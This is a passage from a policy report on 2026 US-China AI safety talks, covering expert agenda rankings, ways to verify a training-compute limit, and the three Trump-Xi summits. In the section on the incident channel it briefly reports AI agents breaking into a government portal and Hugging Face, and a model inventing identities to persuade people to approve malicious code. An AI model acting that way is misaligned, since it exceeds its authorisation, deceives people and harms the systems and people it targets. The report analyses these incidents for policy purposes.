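- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that current or near-future models could enable
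- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Repairing open-source software is not among these four, so it must have scored lower on value or with the second group. The first three overlap heavily, since the usual fear about biosecurity is that a terrorist will get help from an AI model. They are close to being a single popular subject, and a differently worded list might have produced a different top four.

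Thirteen people are too few to support fine distinctions. If one former official had rated a subject 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel also found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, so they may share his view that talking is the first step and that treaties are unlikely soon.

The difference between the groups is probably more informative than the ranking. The former officials have watched China break off talks over unrelated crises, so they are better judges of how negotiations fail, but they may be too ready to assume that talks on AI will go as earlier talks did. The second group knows the technology better, but its members choose to take part in unofficial talks, so they presumably believe that talking works. No Chinese officials took part, so the feasibility scores involve a lot of guesswork about Beijing.

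### What Chinese scholars propose

Three Chinese scholars have published their own lists of subjects the two sides could work on, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised in May 2026. None of them speaks for the government. Two of the three, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, work at CISS, so some of their agreement with American experts may come from years of meeting them.

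Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would start with misuse by non-state actors, where she sees the best chance of early progress. She then turns to malfunctions, for which she wants a joint technical group that meets regularly, and finally to social effects, such as those on jobs and children. She also proposes that the relevant agencies name emergency contacts, an arrangement that could grow into a fuller crisis channel.

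Sun wants to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and turning the principle into working rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines for its use there. Getting other powers to join may be hard, because Russia opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

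Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that cooperation must be reciprocal, keep to high-risk subjects, and include developing countries. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

| Subject | American experts | Chinese scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Three of the four leading subjects in Kimmel's poll | Xiao's first priority; Sun lists terrorism |
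| Cyberattacks | MacCarthy and Schonander want to exchange good practice; former officials favour repairing open-source software | Xiao wants lists of protected infrastructure and unacceptable attacks; Cai includes the subject |
| Nuclear decisions | Feasible, according to the former officials | Sun wants working rules and more countries; Cai wants red lines |
| Malfunctions and loss of control | MacCarthy and Schonander include failures of reliability | All three include them |
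| Jobs | Not among the leading subjects | Xiao and Sun include them |

The lists match best on nuclear weapons and on keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists. They match less well on biology, which is prominent in the American ranking. Xiao names biological misuse as a logical starting point, but her specific measures concern cyberattacks, fraud and faked content. Cai's list of high-risk subjects leaves biology out. This suggests that Chinese experts have done less to turn concern about biological misuse into proposals, not that they are unwilling to discuss it. Edelman reports hearing about bioterrorism from them, and Chinese scientists signed the London declaration.

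Open-weight models are a harder problem. Two governments that want to keep biological knowledge from terrorists will eventually have to discuss models that anyone can download. Cai objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy out of the talks. Xiao adds that open models can also help defenders, as when an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the subject stays off the agenda, the two sides can still exchange warnings and ways to strengthen safeguards, but stronger safeguards would do little for open models.

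Cai wants both sides to share methods for evaluating and attacking models, though under the test from Bucknall and colleagues, a country in the lead has the most reason to withhold those methods. Washington could offer methods for less sensitive risks, such as false or biased answers, but Chinese officials might then wonder why the Americans withheld the important ones.

Xiao thinks the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda, which left Americans to propose much of it. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would require much less of Washington than the "chips for safety" exchange it rejected in 2024, because existing export controls would stay in place. The United States could still keep those controls out of the safety talks, as it wants to, but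 the Commerce Department would have to time its announcements around the meetings.

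## Whether either side could check that the other keeps its word

Exchanging warnings and testing methods, which experts on both sides favour, requires little checking. If China shared a poor testing method, American engineers would find out when they tried it and lose only some time. A government that withheld a warning would leave the other no worse off than before the incident channel existed. But neither government is likely to accept limits on development unless it can catch cheating in time to respond.

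McGuire writes that any agreement constraining China's AI development "would be impossible to verify". He was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, so he knows how inspections work, but his article doesn't discuss the verification methods that engineers have proposed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement if they had the political will, although most of the methods need years of research first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also hopeful about the long term and cautious about the present in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It had not been peer-reviewed.

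### What an inspector would need to know

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector must establish both that the declared data centres were used as their owners claim and that the country has no undeclared ones. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

The table below draws on both studies and on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), in which Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that US export officials could introduce within about a year.

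| Method | What it would reveal | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much compute a country has | Size and location of data centres, including military ones | Could start now if inspectors had access |
| Recording training runs | What the chips did | Models, data and code | Most versions need years of research |
| Checking location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Little else | Prototype works on Nvidia's H100 chip |
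| Inspecting sites | Whether the declared chips are present | Equipment and layout | Already in use for export controls |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the whistleblower knows | Could start now, but nobody knows how well it would work |

### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would first count the chips using company declarations, site visits and factory records, then install cameras so that no chip could leave unnoticed. The first count is the weak point, because a country could hide some of its chips before the inspectors arrived, and the cameras would not record them.

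Location checks could replace some of the visits. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

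A cheat can delay the chip's reply to the server so that the chip seems farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed cables can also make it seem closer, presumably because the estimates assume ordinary internet delays. Stealing the chip's key is worse, because another computer near the server could then answer for the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network measurements as a supplement, insufficient on their own.

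The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But it works only once the chip is running in a data centre, so it can't detect chips that disappear during shipping. It also can't show what a chip is doing, or whether someone in another country is renting it.

### Recording what the chips do

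To check a limit on training, inspectors would have to know how a data centre used its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the owner records every job and shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could test the record by rerunning part of a job and comparing the results. They could also use chip logs, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or power meters.

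All of these methods have weaknesses. A chip's log is only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer, and neither country would trust a manufacturer from the other. Developers could write code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. It is hard to tell one kind of job from another using power readings alone. Baker and colleagues suggest plausible answers to each problem they identify, but expect that cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until research progresses substantially.

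Recording also puts a developer's most valuable secrets at risk, because inspectors need its code and data to repeat part of a training run. They would have to do this on a computer that both countries trust not to leak the code and data. Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the unsolved problems.

Inspectors could also take a cruder approach and, without looking at the code, limit how much data can enter or leave small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time. The chips could still answer users' questions, which involves sending only text, but the groups couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that joint training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need physical access and only minor changes to existing technology. It would suit data centres that only run finished models, since a company could no longer use those chips for a large training run.

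### Inspectors and insiders

An American smuggling case shows how someone might deceive inspectors visiting a data centre. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

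Inspectors can guard against this by switching machines on and checking the chips' keys. They could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an embassy. This would work well against smuggling because a chip in another country would probably arrive late. It would work less well for a treaty, since a chip from a secret site in the same country could arrive on time.

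Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones, but a country that wanted to cheat could use AI to fake the footage of its data centre. Any inspection limited to declared sites can also miss undeclared activity, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq, where they missed a secret weapons programme.

Whistleblowers could reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. They could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and the bill would protect them from dismissal.

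But that bill covers people who report a company to the US government. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project could be charged with espionage, and so could an American with a security clearance. An agreement would have to protect such people from their own governments. Baker and colleagues also point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff can fail too, because some people lie well. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent, but outsiders find it hard to confirm their evidence.

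### A limit on training compute, worked through

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a single model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a developer achieves 40% of that in practice, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁷ operations would then take 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 690 million chip-hours.

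A country that wanted to do this secretly could use fewer chips if it was prepared to wait longer:

| Length of the secret run | H100 chips needed | Equivalent in sites of 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 320,000 | 64 |
| 180 days | 160,000 | 32 |
| One year | 80,000 | 16 |

An undeclared stock of about 80,000 chips would therefore be enough to exceed the limit within a year. A developer could also train a model up to the limit openly, then use the hidden chips to double the amount of training. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might work together on one training run. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each site would use about seven megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre. These figures somewhat overstate how easy cheating would be, because they assume that 80,000 chips split across 16 sites can train as efficiently as one large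 cluster.

Smugglers have already moved chips in comparable numbers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, though they went to many buyers.

A country could also cheat with chips it had declared. Two million H100s supply about 17.5 billion chip-hours in a year, and the forbidden run would use only 4% of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours, or more than 99.6% if the country had 20 million chips.

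The country with more chips is therefore harder to check, and at present that is the United States. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. On that estimate, China would have a harder time verifying America's compliance than America would have verifying China's, though McGuire's concern is with verifying China's.

A stricter limit of 10²⁶ operations would be even harder to check, since 8,000 hidden chips could break it in a year. Better training methods also make checking harder, because developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so the governments would have to keep lowering the limit. A cheat would need 800,000 hidden chips and over a gigawatt of power to break a looser limit of 10²⁸, which would make it easier to check, but it would also constrain developers less.

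McGuire is probably right that verifying a strict limit is impossible in 2026, because many of the necessary tools don't exist yet. But "impossible" is too strong for a loose limit if both countries admit inspectors, or as a prediction about what research could achieve.

### Whether selling chips would make checking easier

When an American company sells a chip to China, the company has a record of the sale, and the chip contains a key that can prove its identity. Both the record and the key would help an inspector. Some US lawmakers want to require location checks on exported chips, although their aim is to stop smuggling to China rather than to verify an agreement with it.

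The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a looser version that allows a year and accepts other checks, including regular on-site audits. It does not direct the department to require changes to hardware, a kill switch that could disable a chip remotely, or a geofence that would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area.

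In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can provide location data for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software covered over 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers that failed to comply.

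Verifying an agreement would require China to accept checks in its own data centres. Its treatment of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, suggests that this would be difficult. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways to access or control it. According to China Daily, the regulator said that some US lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

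Neither point is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it did not (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also rejects proposals to build kill switches into chips, but supports optional software that customers control. Beijing may have had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. But a government can worry about a rival's proposal to track the chips in its data centres even if it hasn't found a backdoor.

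Better design could answer some of this concern. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software can't disable a chip and is open source, so Chinese engineers could inspect the code. But design can't make the monitoring reciprocal. Huizenga's amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so American officials could learn where exported chips were while China learned nothing about American data centres. An agreement would need checks that applied to both countries, using devices that both had examined.

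Checks could not rely on American sales to track chips that China made itself, because no American company would have a record of them or control their keys. Inspectors would have to count them at Chinese factories, or the United States would have to trust checks that China had built. If American firms produced computing power equal to ten million H100s in a year, McGuire's 2% would give China the equivalent of 200,000, more than twice the hidden stock needed to break the limit in the example.

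Selling more chips would also give inspectors more chip-hours to account for. It would make checking easier only if Chinese companies bought monitored American chips instead of unmonitored Chinese ones. In late 2026, American policy was moving away from such sales. Nvidia had stopped selling its H200 chips to China, and Eastland reports that the defence bill would also block sales of more advanced chips for at least 18 months. Congress was therefore close to requiring a way to track American chips while leaving fewer of them in China to track.

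Export controls can help with verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that the controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part in an agreement. But China would have to be one of them, and if the controls lead Chinese companies to build data centres with domestic chips, American officials will know less about how much compute China has.

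## The 2026 summits, where AI and trade were negotiated together

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and none of their AI agreements would require inspections. In Beijing in May, they agreed to restart official talks. In Washington in September, they named the talks and promised an incident channel. In Shenzhen in November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also led the trade negotiations, which progressed over the same months. The summits are therefore the most direct evidence on whether trade helps the two countries cooperate on AI.

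### Beijing in May

Trump was in Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI. It describes two new institutions as the "cornerstone" of the agreement: a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment to discuss investment. Most of the rest covers market access and purchases, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm products.

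The evidence that the leaders also agreed on AI talks comes from what people said around the summit. Bessent described talks that would keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published ten days after the summit, credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The White House did not advertise the AI talks as an achievement in May, possibly because it had nothing to show yet.

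The two governments evidently did not need to settle their other disputes before agreeing to talk about AI. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and Bessent's Treasury Department had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

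### Washington in September

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The weekend before, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for talks that covered both trade and AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful," according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI exchanges as part of the economic and trade consultations.

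The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on September 25. China published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. Several news outlets quoted or summarised the American text, including The Korea Times in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Yeni Safak in *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*.

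| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
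| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | Consensus on "recommendations" for better treatment | An "arrangement" for reciprocal cuts, with instructions to carry it out |
| Coal | China will import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
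| Arms control | Trump argued for talks between the United States, Russia and China | Not mentioned |

As written, the AI agreement was no vaguer than the trade agreement. The two governments' paragraphs on AI are almost identical apart from the name, so the negotiators probably settled the wording together. Their accounts of trade differ much more. China presented the tariff cuts as decided, while the White House called them recommendations. The Free Press Journal's *Trump-Xi Talks* points out that neither government gave the new rates, the size of the cuts or a starting date.

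The dispute over the name is mostly about Trump's preferences. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The name could matter later, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If a future American official read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense, far fewer events would qualify for the channel.

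Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments thought they had already held one. The most likely candidate is the meeting between Bessent and He. If so, the first official exchange on AI since Geneva was part of a trade negotiation.

### What the incident channel covers

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

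The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on the definition. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

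None of the named targets was Chinese. If the channel covers only attacks that reach the other country, Washington would have had no duty to report any of these incidents. If it covers any serious failure of control, American officials would have had to tell Beijing about weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards while the companies were still fixing them. Security agencies in Washington would probably resist that, as would their counterparts in Beijing if the failure were at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

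A narrower rule might be easier to accept. Each government could promise to report an incident when one of its country's AI systems was attacking computers in the other country, or when an attack might look deliberate. Governments would be less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, but engineers would learn less from each other's failures.

Eight days before Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that the Dialogue had begun and the two sides were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance the Dialogue in Shenzhen. He listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

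That is a reasonable agenda, and the exchange of testing practice is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed. But China's published account of Shenzhen mentions neither the Dialogue nor the channel. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in November. If so, the governments could say they had kept their promise even if no AI specialists from the two sides had met.

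### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American claims about AI come from interviews and a press conference.

| Statement | Speaker and occasion | In China's account? |
|---|---|---|
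| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent, CNBC, November 20 | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, NBC | No |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, press conference, November 20 | No |
| "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Trump, Fox News | No |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, in the meeting | Yes, as Xi's view |
| An action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries | Both sides | Yes, as an agreement |

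The summit's headline phrase, "minimum guardrails", comes from Trump's interview and doesn't appear in the Chinese text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". By his account, they agreed that some safeguards would be good but did not discuss which ones.

Bessent's claim about military decisions is more specific, and he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes three versions of it: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

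These promises differ. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends a hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. This would break the first promise, because the drones make military decisions without a person. It would satisfy the third, because a person launched the operation. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. The United States has reason to prefer the loosest reading, since Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

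Even the loosest version of the Shenzhen agreement covers more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima sentence, while the account of the Shenzhen agreement comes from one American official, the Treasury Secretary, who doesn't command any of the forces the agreement would bind. The White House didn't answer The Epoch Times's request for more detail before the article was published.

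China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent overstated the agreement, because China's main account of the Lima meeting also left out an agreed sentence on military AI. Xi's words about human control are broad enough to cover weapons, but they are close to what he had said in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, so they don't indicate a new commitment. If both governments published an identical sentence, that would settle the matter, as it did in 2024.

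Trump and Xi spoke very differently about governing AI. Xi called for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress the technology. He told Fox News afterwards that he could accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Asked how the agreement fitted with the race for AI, Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead".

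The two positions can coexist as long as the agenda stays modest. In Shenzhen, Xi did not ask for limits on development, and Trump can warn Beijing about an incident without any American company losing a sale. But Trump's condition seems to rule out a cap on training compute, which would restrain American companies more than Chinese ones if it were set near the frontier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that around the September summit, Trump had also refused to slow American development or open American AI to China.

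The leaders expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why the talks restarted

The best-supported reason for restarting the talks is fear of what criminals and terrorists could do with new models. Bessent cited this danger in May when he explained the purpose of the talks. By that spring, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the scientists at the London dialogue had warned about unskilled attackers. In September, Xi similarly said the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

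How much Mythos contributed is uncertain. The timing fits, but Chen Yixin, China's State Security Minister, published his warning about the model four months after the leaders agreed to talk, and neither government named a model in its September text on AI. Beijing may have concluded from Mythos that it needed information from Washington, or Chen may have been explaining a policy that his government adopted for other reasons.

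The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into real systems without anyone ordering it, came too late to explain the decision in May. They better explain why, as Berkowitz reports, Bessent was concentrating on a channel for incidents by September. Chinese experts had already proposed similar arrangements, but the incidents probably made the idea more urgent.

However, each official described the other country's technology as the threat. Chen worried about American models attacking China. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. These fears give both sides a reason to want warnings, but also a reason to keep building their own models.

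Neither leadership had much sympathy for the larger fear that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity, at least when American companies raised it. Trump called it a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Beijing was just as suspicious of the companies' motives. Xi's phrase about human control covers this fear, but the evidence suggests that Trump's administration was more concerned about cyberattacks and misuse.

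### Whether trade made the difference

The published agreements don't make AI cooperation depend on trade. Trade is the fifth item in China's September list and AI is the seventh, and neither item refers to the other. In the passages that news outlets quoted, the White House did not make the tariff relief conditional on the AI talks. If China stopped attending the AI Dialogue, nothing in those texts would entitle the United States to withdraw a tariff cut.

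The goods also have little to do with AI. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) lists seafood, logs, cosmetics and medical devices among the American exports, and toys, small appliances and children's car seats among the Chinese ones. The Board of Trade handles only non-sensitive goods, which presumably don't include advanced chips. So the summits can show whether trade in general helps with AI safety, but not whether selling AI technology does.

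Negotiators can link subjects without putting the link in writing. Bessent could have told He privately that a good result on AI would make the tariff cuts easier to win support for in Washington, and the published texts would look the same. Evidence for or against a link must therefore come from timing and behaviour, which fit three explanations to different degrees.

**Trade talks made it easier to start talks on AI.** The strongest evidence is that Bessent and He already met regularly to negotiate tariffs, so they could add AI without choosing new negotiators or finding a new date. The Biden administration had sent a separate delegation to Geneva for AI talks, and the two governments never agreed on a second meeting. In Washington, Xi linked cooperation to trade, saying that to keep economic ties stable "the list of cooperation needs to be lengthened". In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,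 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the researcher He Weiwen calls trade an "anchor" for the relationship.

But discussing trade and AI at the same meetings doesn't mean that trade gives the two governments an incentive to cooperate on AI. The dates don't fit well with one version of the argument, that success in trade builds trust, which then spreads to harder subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was a relatively easy place to start and could build "more mutual trust". But the governments agreed on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel seven weeks before the Board of Trade first met, by video, on November 13, so any trust they had in September did not come from the Board's work.

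The trade truce is a better candidate, because it began in 2025, before any of the summits. In September the two sides extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027. The two governments would have found it harder to hold three friendly meetings during a tariff war, and the AI agreements came out of those meetings. This is trade's most plausible contribution. AI could also help sustain the truce by giving the leaders another reason to protect it.

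Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips and on renting them remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety. Disputes over chips also hadn't prevented the nuclear statement in Lima. Beijing was therefore willing to talk about AI risks while losing access to the most relevant American technology. But the truce and the promised tariff relief remained in place, so the episode can't show what Beijing would do if trade as a whole broke down.

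**Shared alarm about AI** explains the subject of the talks better than trade does. Trade in toys or soybeans gives two governments no reason to set up a line for AI incidents, and the change in emphasis between May and September followed a summer of such incidents. Shared alarm also explains why the talks survived the sanctions and accusations that surrounded the Beijing summit.

Alarm is a poor explanation for why the governments did so little. Officials who feared an imminent attack by a runaway agent would presumably have agreed within weeks on who should answer the phone and what they should report. Yet seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as something to establish. Bureaucratic delay could account for some of this, but Trump's dismissal of the larger danger makes it hard to believe that alarm alone brought the two presidents together.

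**The leaders wanted results to announce.** CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance", and China's list of eight results included two pandas and a shared memory of the Second World War. A promise to exchange views fits easily into such a list because it sounds important and requires almost nothing of either side. Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" fit this explanation very well. The schedule fits it too, since four meetings in one year, with Miami still to come, create a constant need for something new to report.

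The wish for announcements explains the Beijing summit less well. The White House didn't mention AI in its May fact sheet, as it would have if it had mainly wanted an AI agreement to show the public. That wish also can't explain why Bessent pressed for an incident channel in particular, when the leaders could have announced a conference or a joint prize with less risk of embarrassment.

AI probably got onto the agenda because of alarm about misuse and accidents, while the trade negotiations provided the people and meetings to discuss it. The desire for results helps explain why the agreements were so loose. On this reading, trade made it easier to start talking, but nothing from the three summits suggests that either government came to value AI safety more because it was selling the other more goods.

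Another drawback of this arrangement is that the same few officials handle both subjects, so a tariff dispute could take up the time they would have spent on AI, even if neither government meant to punish the other. The truce expires on January 10, which may show more clearly than any of the summits whether the AI talks depend on trade. If it lapses and the AI Dialogue still meets, the shared alarm is strong enough to keep the talks going without a trade truce. If Beijing or Washington suspends the Dialogue in response to new tariffs, the talks did depend on trade, and trade disputes could end them.

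## Why trade might make rivals cooperate, and what research on conflict has found

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade keeps the peace, and in 1795 Immanuel Kant listed commerce among the foundations of lasting peace. Social scientists have since tested the idea on thousands of pairs of countries. They studied war and threats of war, not joint regulation, so their results apply only partly to AI safety. But the theories they tested are more precise than the claim that trade builds trust, and they help identify the kinds of trade that could change how a government treats a rival.

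### How trade could help

Trade gives both sides more to lose from a conflict. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) reviews estimates of how much trade is lost. Glick and Taylor, using data from 1870 to 1997, found that trade between countries at war fell by 85%. Thoenig and two colleagues found a drop of 38% in data that start in 1950 and include lesser disputes. Some trade can survive even serious fighting. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7% in 2012 to 9.9% in 2016, after the conflict between them began, but Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

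The threat of losing exports could matter more in a decision about AI safety than in a decision about war. A government that goes to war is prepared to lose soldiers and cities, and lost exports may seem minor by comparison. Glick and Taylor estimated that the Second World War permanently cost the countries that fought it an average of 6.6% of their GDP, and that lost trade cost them 2.5%. A government deciding whether to restrain its AI developers doesn't face the losses of a war, so trade could be a larger part of its decision. It might still accept the loss of exports if it thought that winning the AI race would give it a decisive advantage.

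Trade also creates ties between people in different countries, and *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) describes Kant's view that such ties encourage accommodation. They could also carry information, which matters because ignorance is one cause of war. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) explains that two governments can usually find a settlement both prefer to fighting if they know each other's aims and limits, but may miss it if they misjudge each other. In AI, though, the most useful information is what a model can do and which tests it has failed. Companies guard much of this closely, and ordinary sales reveal little of it.

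Companies that earn money in both countries have a reason to lobby against conflict. As Ito points out in *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025), voters can remove a democratic government that ignores appeals from citizens and firms not to fight an important trading partner. But because exporters want to keep their sales, they might lobby just as hard against a government that threatened to stop those sales over a safety failure.

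The most direct way to use trade is for a country that sells something valuable to threaten to withhold it. The IDAIS scientists' plan to enforce their red lines through market access relied on this kind of threat. But a government would have to be willing to interrupt trade that its own exporters want to protect.

### How trade could make rivalry worse

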